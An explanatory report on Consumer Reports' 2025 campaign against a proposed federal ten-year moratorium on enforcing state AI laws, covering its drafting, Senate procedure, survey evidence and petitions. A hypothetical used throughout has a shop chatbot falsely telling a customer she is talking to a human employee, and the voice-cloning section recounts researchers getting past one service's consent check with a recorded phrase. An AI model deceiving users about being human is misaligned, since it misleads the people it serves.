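# Consumer Reports' 2025 campaign against the federal moratorium on state AI laws

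## What the moratorium would have stopped states from doing

Consumer Reports is a US nonprofit that tests products and lobbies for consumers. In 2025 it campaigned against a provision in a federal budget bill, H.R. 1, that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing their AI laws. It issued public statements, ran a petition and joined other groups in a letter to the Senate. The Senate struck the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

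The House bill titled the provision "Moratorium", and the name survived several rewrites. Congress had no general AI law at the time, but Utah, Colorado, California and other states did. How much of that state law would have been blocked depends on the draft, and within each draft on a few words.

### Preemption, reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Usually, Congress sets a rule that overrides conflicting state rules. In a law journal article, Hung (2026) treats the moratorium as a more drastic case, a federal statute that threatened to prevent local lawmaking entirely.

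The choice of a budget bill mattered because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. However, the Byrd rule, named after the late Senator Robert Byrd, keeps provisions without a real budgetary effect out of a reconciliation bill. It also excludes provisions whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to their policy purpose, as the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, explained.

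Any senator can object to a provision under the rule. The presiding officer then decides on the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan adviser on procedure. Keeping a provision after a ruling against it takes 60 votes, according to *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), a resource page from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that opposed the measure. A ban on enforcing state AI laws neither spends nor raises money, so the moratorium was vulnerable to an objection from the start.

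### The House text

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the first version of the moratorium on 14 May 2025, voting 29–24 along party lines, the National Law Review reported. That version was in Section 43201(c). The House of Representatives' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), as sent to the House floor, would have barred states and their subdivisions for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

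Before the floor vote, House Republicans reworded the moratorium to cover state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI systems that had "entered into interstate commerce", and added an exception for criminal penalties. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' article *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

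The moratorium's broad definitions gave it much of its reach. It defined an AI system as anything, including hardware, that runs "in whole or in part" on AI. It defined an automated decision system as any computational process, derived from AI or merely from "statistical modeling" or "data analytics", whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces a human decision. That would include a decades-old statistical model that produces credit scores.

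The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws, though they could still have passed them. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought few states would bother to pass laws they could not enforce. The moratorium would have applied to existing laws as well as new ones, and to cities as well as states. Her examples of affected laws include the bans on rent-setting algorithms in San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis.

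The House text then listed what states could go on enforcing:

- laws whose "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline permits and similar procedures so as to help its adoption;
- laws that place no substantive requirement on AI (on design, data handling, documentation, civil liability and so on), unless the requirement comes from federal law, or from a generally applicable law that treats comparable non-AI systems "in the same manner";
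- laws that charge no fee or bond, unless it is reasonable, cost-based and equal for AI and comparable systems;
- any provision, to the extent that breaking it carries a criminal penalty.

The drafting is odd because "and" joins the first three exceptions, while "or" sets the criminal exception apart. Read literally, a state law would have to meet all three tests at once, so even a law that treated AI even-handedly would qualify only if it existed mainly to promote AI. That reading leaves the clause on generally applicable laws with almost no effect, and is very unlikely to be what the drafters wanted. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treated the exceptions as separate. Still, the literal wording would have supported a company fighting a state lawsuit.

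### Two rules for one chatbot

Suppose a shop's website chatbot tells a customer that she is talking to a member of staff. Two state rules might apply. One requires businesses to disclose that their AI chatbots are not human. The other is an ordinary ban on deceiving customers that doesn't mention AI.

Some states already had disclosure rules of this kind. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in effect since May 2024, requires certain businesses to tell consumers that they are dealing with generative AI. Maine enacted a chatbot disclosure law on 12 June 2025, three weeks after the House vote.

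The House text would have covered the disclosure rule because the rule regulates an AI system. The exception for laws that promote AI would not apply, since the rule's purpose is to inform customers. The rule also imposes a state-law requirement on AI that comparable software without AI does not face, because the legislature wrote it for AI chatbots. If the penalty is a civil fine, the criminal exception would not apply either. The rule would have stayed on the books, but the state could not have enforced it until 2035. Haykel reached the same conclusion about Utah's act and gave it the highest of three ratings for the likelihood that the moratorium would void it.

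The deception ban has a better chance of surviving the moratorium. It arguably falls outside the moratorium altogether, since it regulates lying and not software. But "otherwise regulating" is broad, and an attorney general who sued the shop over its chatbot would be restricting what an AI system may do. The ban would then need an exception, most obviously the one for generally applicable laws. A false statement breaks the ban whether it comes from an AI chatbot or an old scripted phone menu, so the law treats comparable systems "in the same manner".

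Whether that is enough depends on the meaning of "and". On the strictest reading, a deception statute fails the first test because its main purpose is not to promote AI. A state could then rely on the criminal exception, but only for the parts of the statute that carry a criminal penalty. No court ever had to choose between the readings, and how much state law the exceptions would have saved became one of the campaign's main disputes.

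### Broadband money

On 5 June, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, released a new draft that moved the moratorium into the statute behind the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. BEAD is a federal fund of about $42.5 billion that the government distributes through the states to extend internet access.

The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces the text of the Senate draft. Subsection (q) repeated the House's ten-year bar almost word for word. Subsection (p) tied the bar to the budget by forbidding the government to commit BEAD money to a state "not in compliance with subsection (q)". The draft also put $500 million of new money into BEAD and opened the program to AI infrastructure. The House bill had also included $500 million, but that money was for the Commerce Department's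 own computer systems and had no connection to the states. The Senate draft also let the department "deobligate", or take back, grants from a state that broke the moratorium.

Cruz's draft dropped the exception for criminal penalties. It loosened the exception for generally applicable laws by removing the "in the same manner" test and giving "a body of common law" (judge-made law, such as the law of negligence) as an example. Under this version, the shop's disclosure rule would be no safer. The deception ban would be a little safer, though the draft kept the troublesome "and".

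The Center for American Progress thought this draft would probably fail the Byrd rule because subsection (q) still read like a freestanding ban. But the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared it over the weekend of 21–22 June, so it could pass by simple majority. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) called the ruling a surprise.

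The amount of money subject to the condition was still in dispute. Cruz maintained that the condition applied only to the new $500 million. On 25 June he published a revision that renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* described the $500 million program as "optional". By this account, a state could keep its AI laws and lose only the new money.

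Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the wording applied to the whole fund, though the new money made up just 1.2% of it. By her reading, the condition blocked spending under "this section", which meant the entire BEAD statute. The Commerce Department had already committed the original money to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to the internet providers and contractors who would build the networks. The revised text covered that second step too. The department could also take back a state's money and reissue it with the new condition attached.

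She used Utah as an example, which had a $317 million allocation and a law on AI disclosure. She argued that even if Utah requested none of the new money, it would have to certify that it was complying with the moratorium before it could pay anyone to lay cable.

Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, judged her reading the most likely to prevail in court. But they also noted that subsection (q) said no state "may enforce" the laws in question, and that nothing in the text made the loss of grant money the only remedy. Courts have allowed private companies to sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. An AI company could therefore probably use the moratorium as a defense against a state's lawsuit, or ask a federal court for a ruling before the state sued.

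Arnold and Bullock thought this broke the Byrd rule, because the moratorium had to be a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending, and a third party's right to sue is not part of an agreement between the Commerce Department and a state. A state that took the money would have faced more than a funding penalty, because the shop with the chatbot could have had a court dismiss the case against it.

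Senators said MacDonough reopened her review within days and asked for a rewrite, according to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). On 27 June she cleared the provision again, and Cruz declared the issue "settled" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. By then the drafters had reportedly narrowed the text. On 30 June Cantwell was still warning that all $42.45 billion could be at stake and Cruz was still denying it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). Arnold and Bullock considered both of their objections relevant to the text as it stood that afternoon.

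### The Blackburn-Cruz text

The third version came from a negotiation with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican opponent of the moratorium. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024, which gives people rights over their own voices, including simulations of them, and she did not want the moratorium to override it. She and Cruz agreed on new text on 29 June, but the deal collapsed before the Senate could vote on it.

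The new text cut the moratorium from ten years to five. It also listed kinds of law that would count as generally applicable and so survive: bans on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", laws that keep children safe online or prohibit sexual abuse images of them, and laws that give people rights over their own name, image, voice or likeness. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* quotes the clause, which exempted these laws only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

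That condition may have undone the exemptions. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, argued from the punctuation that it applied to the whole list, not only the last item, the common law. The ELVIS Act would then risk losing its exemption, because its burden falls almost entirely on AI companies. So would any law against a harm that AI mostly causes, because the more closely the law targets that harm, the more disproportionate its burden looks. Arnold and Bullock acknowledged that other readings were possible but expected companies to litigate the point anyway.

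The moratorium now exempted the deception ban by name, but the shop could now argue that a lawsuit over its chatbot unduly burdened AI. In Cantwell's view, the moratorium still covered the disclosure rule, because such rules apply only to AI systems.

### No federal rule in exchange

None of the three versions would have replaced the suspended state laws with federal consumer protections. Section 43201 of the House bill consisted of an appropriation, a list of what the Commerce Department could spend it on, the moratorium and some definitions. The Senate drafts added broadband money and conditions on it. Supporters expected Congress to write a national framework during the pause, but the moratorium would have run its full term whether or not Congress wrote one.

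The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), a letter to Senate leaders that six state attorneys general also signed, called it "highly unusual" for Congress to preempt the states where it had no corresponding law. The letter contrasted this with federal privacy law, in which the statutes on medical and financial records set national rules and leave states free to adopt stricter ones. California has done so for both. The moratorium would have removed the states' AI rules without replacing them with federal ones. The Federal Trade Commission could still have used its existing powers to pursue a business for deceiving its customers, but no general federal law required a business to disclose that its chatbot was a machine.

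## Consumer Reports' argument for state protection, and the replies

Consumer Reports based its case on the lack of federal AI rules. It issued two statements in May 2025, the first on the day after the House text appeared and the second on 20 May. Both were written around quotations from Grace Gedye, its AI policy analyst. Their argument has four premises: AI causes specific harms to consumers, Congress has not legislated against those harms, the states have, and the moratorium would remove the states' rules without replacing them.

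Supporters of the moratorium barely contested the last premise, which anyone could check against the bill. They argued that ordinary consumer law already dealt with the harms, and that separate AI rules in every state would hurt consumers more than help them.

### The harms

In its first statement, Consumer Reports listed harms that states would no longer be able to address, including intimate deepfakes (fake sexual images, audio or video of a real person), biased or mistaken high-stakes decisions, chatbots that don't disclose that they aren't human, and retaliation against whistleblowers. Gedye also mentioned market manipulation and threats to critical infrastructure, but gave no examples of either.

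The moratorium might not have blocked all of these laws. A whistleblower law regulates employers, so a court might have decided that it did not regulate AI. Many state bans on intimate deepfakes carry criminal penalties, so they would have remained partly enforceable under the short-lived exception that the House added after Gedye's first statement.

Consumer Reports based its argument about high-stakes decisions on known failures. Its August position paper, *Erroneous and Unfair AI Decision Systems* (2025), describes a résumé-screening program that picked out having played high school lacrosse and being named Jared as two predictors of good job performance. A hiring test gave high marks for English to someone who had answered only in German. Independent researchers found that a widely used hospital algorithm was biased against Black patients because it predicted who would cost the most money,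 although it was meant to find who would become sickest. These cases show that such errors happen and can be serious, but not how often they happen or whether the recruiters and doctors who would otherwise decide make fewer mistakes.

In March 2025 Consumer Reports published its own tests of six voice-cloning services, which use a short recording of a person's voice to generate new speech in that voice. Justin Brookman, the group's director of technology policy, explained the method in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025). The researchers chose companies with free or cheap tools and varying safeguards, then tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio.

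The researchers easily cloned a voice with four of the six services: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These only asked users to tick a box or otherwise confirm that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI required the speaker to say a particular phrase, but the researchers got past Resemble AI's check by playing a recording from a computer, NBC Miami reported. Descript's check was harder to get past.

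The study covered six products, picked to represent a range of practices, so it can't show what share of the market lacks safeguards. The May statements said that "a majority of the products assessed" had no meaningful safeguards, and that majority was four companies. The study did not measure fraud either. People reported nearly 854,000 imposter scams to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2023, with losses of $2.7 billion, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, but that total covers imposters of every kind, and there is no good count of how many used a cloned voice. Still, a scammer needs only one service that will copy a stranger's voice, and even this small sample shows that such services are easy to find.

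### What the surveys measured

Both statements also cited a survey of 2,022 US adults that NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, ran for the group in May 2024. In the full published results (Consumer Reports, 2024), 72% of respondents said they would be somewhat or very uncomfortable with AI or algorithms grading their video job interview. The figure was 69% for screening them as tenants, 66% for deciding whether they qualified for a personal loan, and just under 60% for helping a hospital with diagnosis and treatment.

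None of these questions referred to regulation or to which level of government should do it. Someone can dislike having an algorithm judge her loan application and still prefer a single national rule, or no new rule. The phrase "AI or algorithms" could also include ordinary credit scoring, so some of the discomfort about lending may have little to do with newer AI.

Two further questions dealt more directly with policy. They asked respondents to imagine that an algorithm had decided whether they got a job interview. According to Consumer Reports' *Many Americans concerned about AI, algorithms*, 83% would want to know what information it had used, and 91% would want a way to correct any errors. Colorado's AI law provided for both. But neither question mentioned a downside, and few people would turn down a chance to correct mistakes about themselves if it had none.

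A later survey did ask about the law, though only in finance. In Consumer Reports' *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026), 57% of Americans did not believe that current laws adequately protected them from the risks of AI in financial services. When AI was involved, 38% wanted protections beyond the existing ones, while 43% wanted the same protections with or without AI. The latter view is close to what the moratorium's supporters said they were offering: one law for everybody and no extra rules for AI.

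The first poll on the moratorium itself came from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that campaigned alongside Consumer Reports, and the polling firm Echelon Insights. They surveyed 1,022 voters in May 2025. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025) reported that 59% opposed using the budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%.

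The campaign also publicized a higher figure, the 81% who agreed that advances in AI are exciting but bring risks, and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". This question is leading because it opens with a claim almost nobody would deny, then describes the moratorium in its opponents' language, with no argument for the other side. Another item, which 70% supported, gave respondents a reason to oppose the moratorium by saying it could roll back protections for children. The 22-point gap between 81% and 59% gives a rough idea of how much the wording mattered.

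The 59% is better evidence, though some of those voters may have objected mainly to putting AI policy in a budget bill. A June poll by YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, had a similar result. The institute's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reports that among 763 people who had voted in 2024, 55% opposed the moratorium, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure. The institute also noted that Americans were unaware of the provision when the House passed it. Many respondents were therefore probably reacting to the pollster's description of a measure they had never heard of. Even so, supporters of the moratorium could not cite public demand for it.

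### What Congress and the states had done

Gedye said Congress had "long abdicated its responsibility" to legislate on new consumer harms. That was fair for most of the harms she listed, but Congress had just acted on intimate deepfakes. On 19 May, the day before the second statement, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act. It makes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, a federal crime and requires platforms to remove them on request.

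Federal law also gave people some rights over automated decisions. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets them correct errors in their credit reports, but Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions* pointed out that the Act doesn't cover many other cases in which a business relies on wrong information. Federal law gave people less protection against voice cloning. Consumer Reports' 2025 petition to the FTC, *Let's stop the artificial intelligence scams!*, noted that no federal law specifically prohibited faking a person's voice without consent.

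As evidence that states had done more, the second statement from Consumer Reports named laws in Colorado, California and Tennessee.

Colorado's Senate Bill 205, passed in 2024, applied to AI used in high-stakes decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, medical care and similar matters. A company had to tell people that it was using such a system, explain any adverse decision, and let them correct wrong personal data and appeal. Companies also had to assess the effects of their systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

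Colorado's SB 205 never took effect. By May 2025 the state's legislators were trying to roll it back, and Governor Jared Polis, the Democrat who had signed it, supported a federal moratorium, according to Privacy Daily's *House Republican*. The legislature postponed the start date to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, the Justice Department joined the suit, and a federal court blocked enforcement, according to Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation.

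Colorado replaced the law before the court had ruled on the merits, and on 14 May 2026 Polis signed the new version, which is based on notice to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The law probably also falls well short of the aims of Consumer Reports, which wants companies to test these systems for bias and accuracy before selling them and periodically afterwards.

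SB 205 weakens the claim that states had already protected their residents, because it was the best-known example and never protected anyone. Its history also gives some support to leaving the matter to the states. Colorado had difficulty with the law and changed it within two years, after a task force that included Gedye studied revisions. The House text would have barred states from enforcing even an improved version until 2035.

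California's SB 942 requires providers of generative AI services with more than a million monthly users to offer a tool that detects whether their own system made a piece of content. They must also embed hidden markers of origin in the images, video and audio their systems produce. California later moved the law's start date from January to August 2026 and extended some duties to large online platforms and makers of recording devices.

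Tennessee's ELVIS Act took effect in July 2024. Consumer Reports described it as a protection for performing artists, but it covers everyone. It also allows lawsuits against those who supply tools made mainly for unauthorized imitation.

Of the three laws, only the ELVIS Act was in force when the House voted. The less prominent examples in the second statement are better evidence that the moratorium would have taken away protections people already had. Twenty states had passed general privacy laws, most with some protection around automated decisions, and a majority of states had laws on intimate deepfakes.

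### Whether ordinary consumer law was enough

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who helped draft the moratorium, thought its critics had misread it. He was answering a letter from 40 state attorneys general, but Gedye had made much the same complaint. He told Privacy Daily that the drafters had "specifically carved out exemptions for broadly based regulations such as consumer protections". States could keep enforcing their laws on deceptive business practices as long as they did not specifically target AI.

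The Consumer Technology Association (2025), a trade group, made the same point to Senate leaders in June. It argued that states could still regulate deception, discrimination and safety risks if they did so in "technology-neutral ways".

The exemption's wording made it doubtful that it would have worked as Obernolte described. If it had, Consumer Reports' own research on voice cloning would support him. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that products with minimal safeguards might already violate consumer protection law, and called for stronger enforcement of that law.

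Brookman's testimony cited the precedent of Qchex, which let customers create checks on any bank account without reasonable safeguards to ensure that they controlled the account. The FTC sued and won, on the ground that failing to prevent foreseeable fraud was an unfair business practice. A cloning service that relies on a ticked box looks similar, and a state with a comparable ban on unfair practices could bring the same kind of case without an AI law.

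Obernolte's reply works less well for automated decisions, because the victims may not know they have anything to complain about. Tenants have sued the screening companies RentGrow and CoreLogic after discovering that software had confused them with similarly named people who had criminal records. Existing law let them sue once they found out. An applicant who receives only a refusal may never learn that software was involved, and so would have no reason to look for an error.

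Consumer Reports' central argument in reply was that secrecy makes existing consumer, civil rights and labor laws hard to enforce. Under SB 205, the applicant would have learned that a system had assessed her and the principal reasons for the refusal, which she would need to know to bring a claim under those laws. Keeping the existing laws therefore does not make up for losing the disclosure rule.

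Supporters of the moratorium could still have replied that a disclosure rule need not mention AI. A state could require landlords to give reasons for every refusal, whether a person or a program made the decision, and Obernolte's exemption would seem to cover that. But such a rule would also apply to landlords who use no software, so the state would have had to regulate many more businesses to give applicants the same protection.

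Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told a House subcommittee that traditional consumer law could not address every AI-specific harm. She cited Amazon, which had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and justified this partly by saying they were valuable for developing AI. The example fits her argument poorly, because the FTC and the Justice Department had used an existing children's privacy law to obtain a settlement from Amazon.

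Enforcement also depends on staff. According to Brookman, the FTC had 1,221 employees in May 2025, down from 1,746 in 1979, and expected further cuts. He added that a 2021 Supreme Court ruling had often left the agency unable to recover consumers' money. These limits are a good reason to want active state enforcers but a weaker reason to want AI-specific state laws, since attorneys general would have kept their general powers if Obernolte was right about the exemption.

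### The patchwork

Business groups objected to the burden of complying with differing state AI laws, an argument that did not depend on whether existing law was sufficient. On 9 June, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and many local chambers and trade associations wrote to Senate leaders about a "growing patchwork" of rules. They said that state and local lawmakers had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills that year, and that small businesses would suffer most because they could not afford to work through conflicting requirements.

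The Consumer Technology Association (2025) had made a similar argument in a May letter to the Speaker of the House. It said that only the largest companies had enough compliance lawyers to handle 50 different regimes, and that the moratorium would therefore help the startups that compete with them.

The objection to a patchwork of state laws has some merit. Legal advice costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, and complying with 50 definitions of "high-risk AI" would be expensive. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who opposed the moratorium, agreed that a patchwork was bad for business, innovation and consumers.

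But the figures in the letters only weakly support their argument. The 1,000 bills were proposals, and most bills never become law. Consumer Reports counted only about 17 bills in 2025 on automated decisions, the subject of SB 205. The Chamber also reported that 25% of small business owners were avoiding AI tools over "legal or compliance issues". That figure came from a report published in September 2024, when few state AI laws were in force, and the phrase could as easily refer to copyright or customer privacy. State laws can also exempt small firms, as SB 942 does with its threshold of a million users.

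Both groups feared for American competitiveness. The Consumer Technology Association warned that overregulation would "cede the future to China" and pointed to Europe as an example of regulating too early. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the House subcommittee that European businesses spend about 40% of their IT budgets on complying with regulations. That figure covers regulation in general, so it is of little help in estimating what a chatbot disclosure rule would cost.

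The association's historical examples don't fit well either. It credited the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 with protecting the early internet from state overreach. The 1996 act set federal rules for a federal regulator to apply, and the 1998 act restricted certain state and local taxes but left consumer protection law alone.

The Chamber also argued that a pause would give Congress time to write national rules. Trahan thought the moratorium would make Congress less likely to act. Her reasoning is plausible, because companies facing many different state laws have a strong motive to accept a federal standard, and ten years without enforceable state laws would remove most of that motive. However, the state laws have survived and Congress still has not passed a statute. By late November 2026, the main federal attempts to override the state laws had come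 from the executive branch.

The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group that favors lighter regulation, claimed that preemption was good for consumers. Yaël Ossowski argued in the group's *Blackburn-Cruz 'AI Moratorium' compromise is a win for tech consumers* that companies selling nationwide tend to follow the rules of the largest states. Consumers in Kansas or South Dakota would then get AI products designed for California's "over-the-top" regulations, which were written by legislators they had not elected. The Chamber also warned of this spillover.

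Companies often standardize on the strictest large market, and Kansans have a fair complaint if they lose a useful product that way. But Ossowski did not name a product that a state AI law had kept from them, or estimate how much such laws raised prices. Spillover can also benefit Kansans. If a company builds SB 942's detection tool for Californians and offers it nationwide, a Kansan can use it to check a suspicious recording. The moratorium would have protected Kansas from California's AI laws, but it would also have stopped Kansas from enforcing its own.

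## The petition, the testimony and the joint letters

Consumer Reports made its case to the Senate on 21 May, the day before the House passed the bill. It later promoted a petition and, the day before the Senate vote, signed a joint letter. It did most of this work with other groups. Its two July statements looking back on the campaign don't mention any letter it sent alone.

### Brookman's testimony

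Justin Brookman testified for Consumer Reports before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The hearing was about deepfakes, and much of it concerned the NO FAKES Act, a bipartisan bill that would give people control over digital copies of their voice and appearance. Marsha Blackburn, the subcommittee's Republican chair and one of the bill's sponsors, would later negotiate with Cruz over the moratorium.

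The written testimony covered the moratorium in one paragraph, under the last of its seven recommendations. Brookman made the same argument as Gedye had in the May statements, but he described the provision as a ban on enacting AI laws, when it barred only their enforcement.

He also answered the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. States had passed "relatively few" laws that specifically regulated AI, he wrote, and those generally dealt with real harms, such as deepfake replicas and opaque decision systems. If there were so few, companies had little to complain about, but the moratorium would also have removed less protection. Brookman wrote elsewhere in the testimony that most of the twenty state privacy laws were too weak to do much about the trade in personal data. His case therefore depended heavily on what states might do in the next ten years.

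Consumer Reports did not object to all preemption. The NO FAKES Act would have overridden many state laws and largely exempted the makers of cloning tools from liability. Brookman criticized that combination but thought the bill could work with amendments. Unlike the moratorium, the bill would have given people a federal right in exchange for the state laws it displaced.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing, includes his spoken remarks. He spent most of his five minutes on voice cloning and scams, then called the moratorium "the wrong idea". Christen Price of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against pornography and sex trafficking, had already objected that the moratorium would discourage AI companies from putting safety first. Senator Amy Klobuchar, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, directed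 her question about the moratorium to Price.

Blackburn then brought up Tennessee's ELVIS Act. She said that until Congress passed a preemptive law, "we can't call for a moratorium on those things". Her position was close to Consumer Reports', but she was defending her own state's law and did not need Brookman to persuade her of its value.

### Counting the petition

Axios reported the first count of petition signatures, more than 25,000, on 4 June. It credited the effort to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI); Accountable Tech, which campaigns against large technology companies; and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. ARI's own announcement, MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*, gave the same figure for the first two weeks. Neither account mentions Consumer Reports.

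Consumer Reports appeared as a partner on 17 June, when Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025) listed it among five coordinators, with Common Sense Media and the three original groups. Ten more organizations supported the campaign, most of them focused on children or young people online, such as Mothers Against Media Addiction and Design It For Us.

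Accountable Tech and Public Citizen attacked the moratorium as a gift to the industry, and James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, said it had no place in a budget bill. Grace Gedye focused on what happens to people after an AI system makes a mistake, especially in finance and health care. She said such mistakes were inevitable and consumers needed a way to correct them. In her view, the moratorium offered consumers no new protection and amounted to telling them "you're on your own".

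The figure of nearly 80,000 came from Consumer Reports alone. On 1 July, it said it had launched a petition and that "nearly 80,000 individuals sent emails" in response. Later that month, in a statement on the White House's AI Action Plan, it said its members had sent "nearly 80,000 emails". The number of people and the number of emails are different counts, because one person can write to both of her senators.

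It is unclear whether 25,000, 60,000 and 80,000 are successive counts of one petition. The steady growth suggests that they are, and Common Sense Media described the June drive as "ongoing". Its announcement also reused a quotation from ARI's president, Brad Carson, that had appeared in ARI's own announcement two weeks earlier. But Consumer Reports wrote of a petition that it had launched and emails from its own members. It could have reached 80,000 without help, since it has six million members and, according to Brookman's testimony, its petitions on AI robocalls and voice cloning had drawn about 50,000 and 55,000 signatures.

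The three figures should not be added together, because the later ones may include the earlier ones. The difference between signatures and emails may matter less. Care2's *Tell Congress*, a copy of the petition on a commercial petition site, contains the passage that Axios quoted. It is written as a message from "your constituent" with a space for the sender's name, so a signature on a form like this could also be sent as an email.

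Even the highest signature count is weak evidence of public opinion, because petition signers are self-selected. The Echelon poll is better evidence. If all 80,000 signers were members of Consumer Reports, they made up a little over 1% of its membership.

### The letter of 30 June

Consumer Reports is confirmed to have signed one joint letter, the day after Blackburn and Cruz agreed on the text of their moratorium amendment. Common Sense Media, ARI, the AI safety group Encode AI and the Young People's Alliance led the letter, which had more than 130 signatories and went to the Senate majority and minority leaders. Cantwell quoted the letter first in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, which she published while trying to strip the moratorium from the bill. Public Citizen, the only coordinator of the petition that did not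 sign the letter, issued its own statement that day, *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025).

The signatories began with the same objection as Arnold and Bullock. States had written many of the supposedly exempt laws to deal with problems that AI and algorithms had created. The groups argued that such laws burden AI by design and would therefore fail the "undue or disproportionate burden" test.

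The groups also said that states would have to prove that their laws passed the test. The clause did not assign the burden of proof, but a state that relied on an exemption would probably have had to show that the exemption covered its law.

The groups used Tennessee's ELVIS Act as their example, a good choice given Blackburn's concern for it. They argued that because Tennessee had passed the act in direct response to AI imitation, its impact on AI was "certain" to be disproportionate, and that the act would probably lose its exemption.

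Their argument fits one part of the act better than another. The Tennessee General Assembly's *HB2091*, the bill that became the ELVIS Act, makes a person liable for knowingly publishing someone's voice or likeness without permission. That rule applies with or without AI, so an advertiser would be equally liable for using an old recording of a singer or a cloned voice without permission. A separate rule makes people liable for supplying "an algorithm, software, tool, or other technology" whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice. It doesn't mention AI either, but in practice it would mostly affect AI companies.

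The act's publishing rule therefore had a reasonable chance of surviving, but its rule on tools was in real danger. Tennessee could have cited the end of the clause, which referred to what was needed to "reasonably effectuate" a law's broader purpose. If the state could not protect voices without restricting cloning tools, the burden on those tools was arguably not "undue". But the word "disproportionate" would still have been a problem. The groups, like Arnold and Bullock, treated the act as a single rule and so probably overstated the danger to it as a whole.

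Supporters of the moratorium saw no danger. Cruz had maintained that even the earlier text did not affect the act "in any way", according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* treated the new list as a clarification, since generally applicable laws were already exempt. The institute instead expected states to stretch the exemption to regulate AI under another name, which could well have happened. But it did not explain what purpose the burden condition served if it did not narrow the exemptions.

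This disagreement supports the groups' next point, that the vague standard would lead to lawsuits, including challenges in cases already under way. In her Senate Commerce Committee release on the Blackburn-Cruz text, Cantwell gave the example of an Arkansas law that has restricted automatic dialing by telemarketers since 1981. She argued that the law was not generally applicable because it treats machines differently from human callers, so a telemarketer could claim that the moratorium blocked it. A court might well have rejected the claim, but the state would still have had to spend money defending the law.

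The groups also argued that the moratorium would not end the patchwork of state laws, because many states would turn down a share of only $500 million and keep their AI laws. This objection is strong if states were free to refuse, as Cruz said. It fails if Cantwell was right that the Commerce Department could use the much larger BEAD fund to force states to accept. Few states could then have refused, and the moratorium would have removed much of the patchwork but left the states much worse off.

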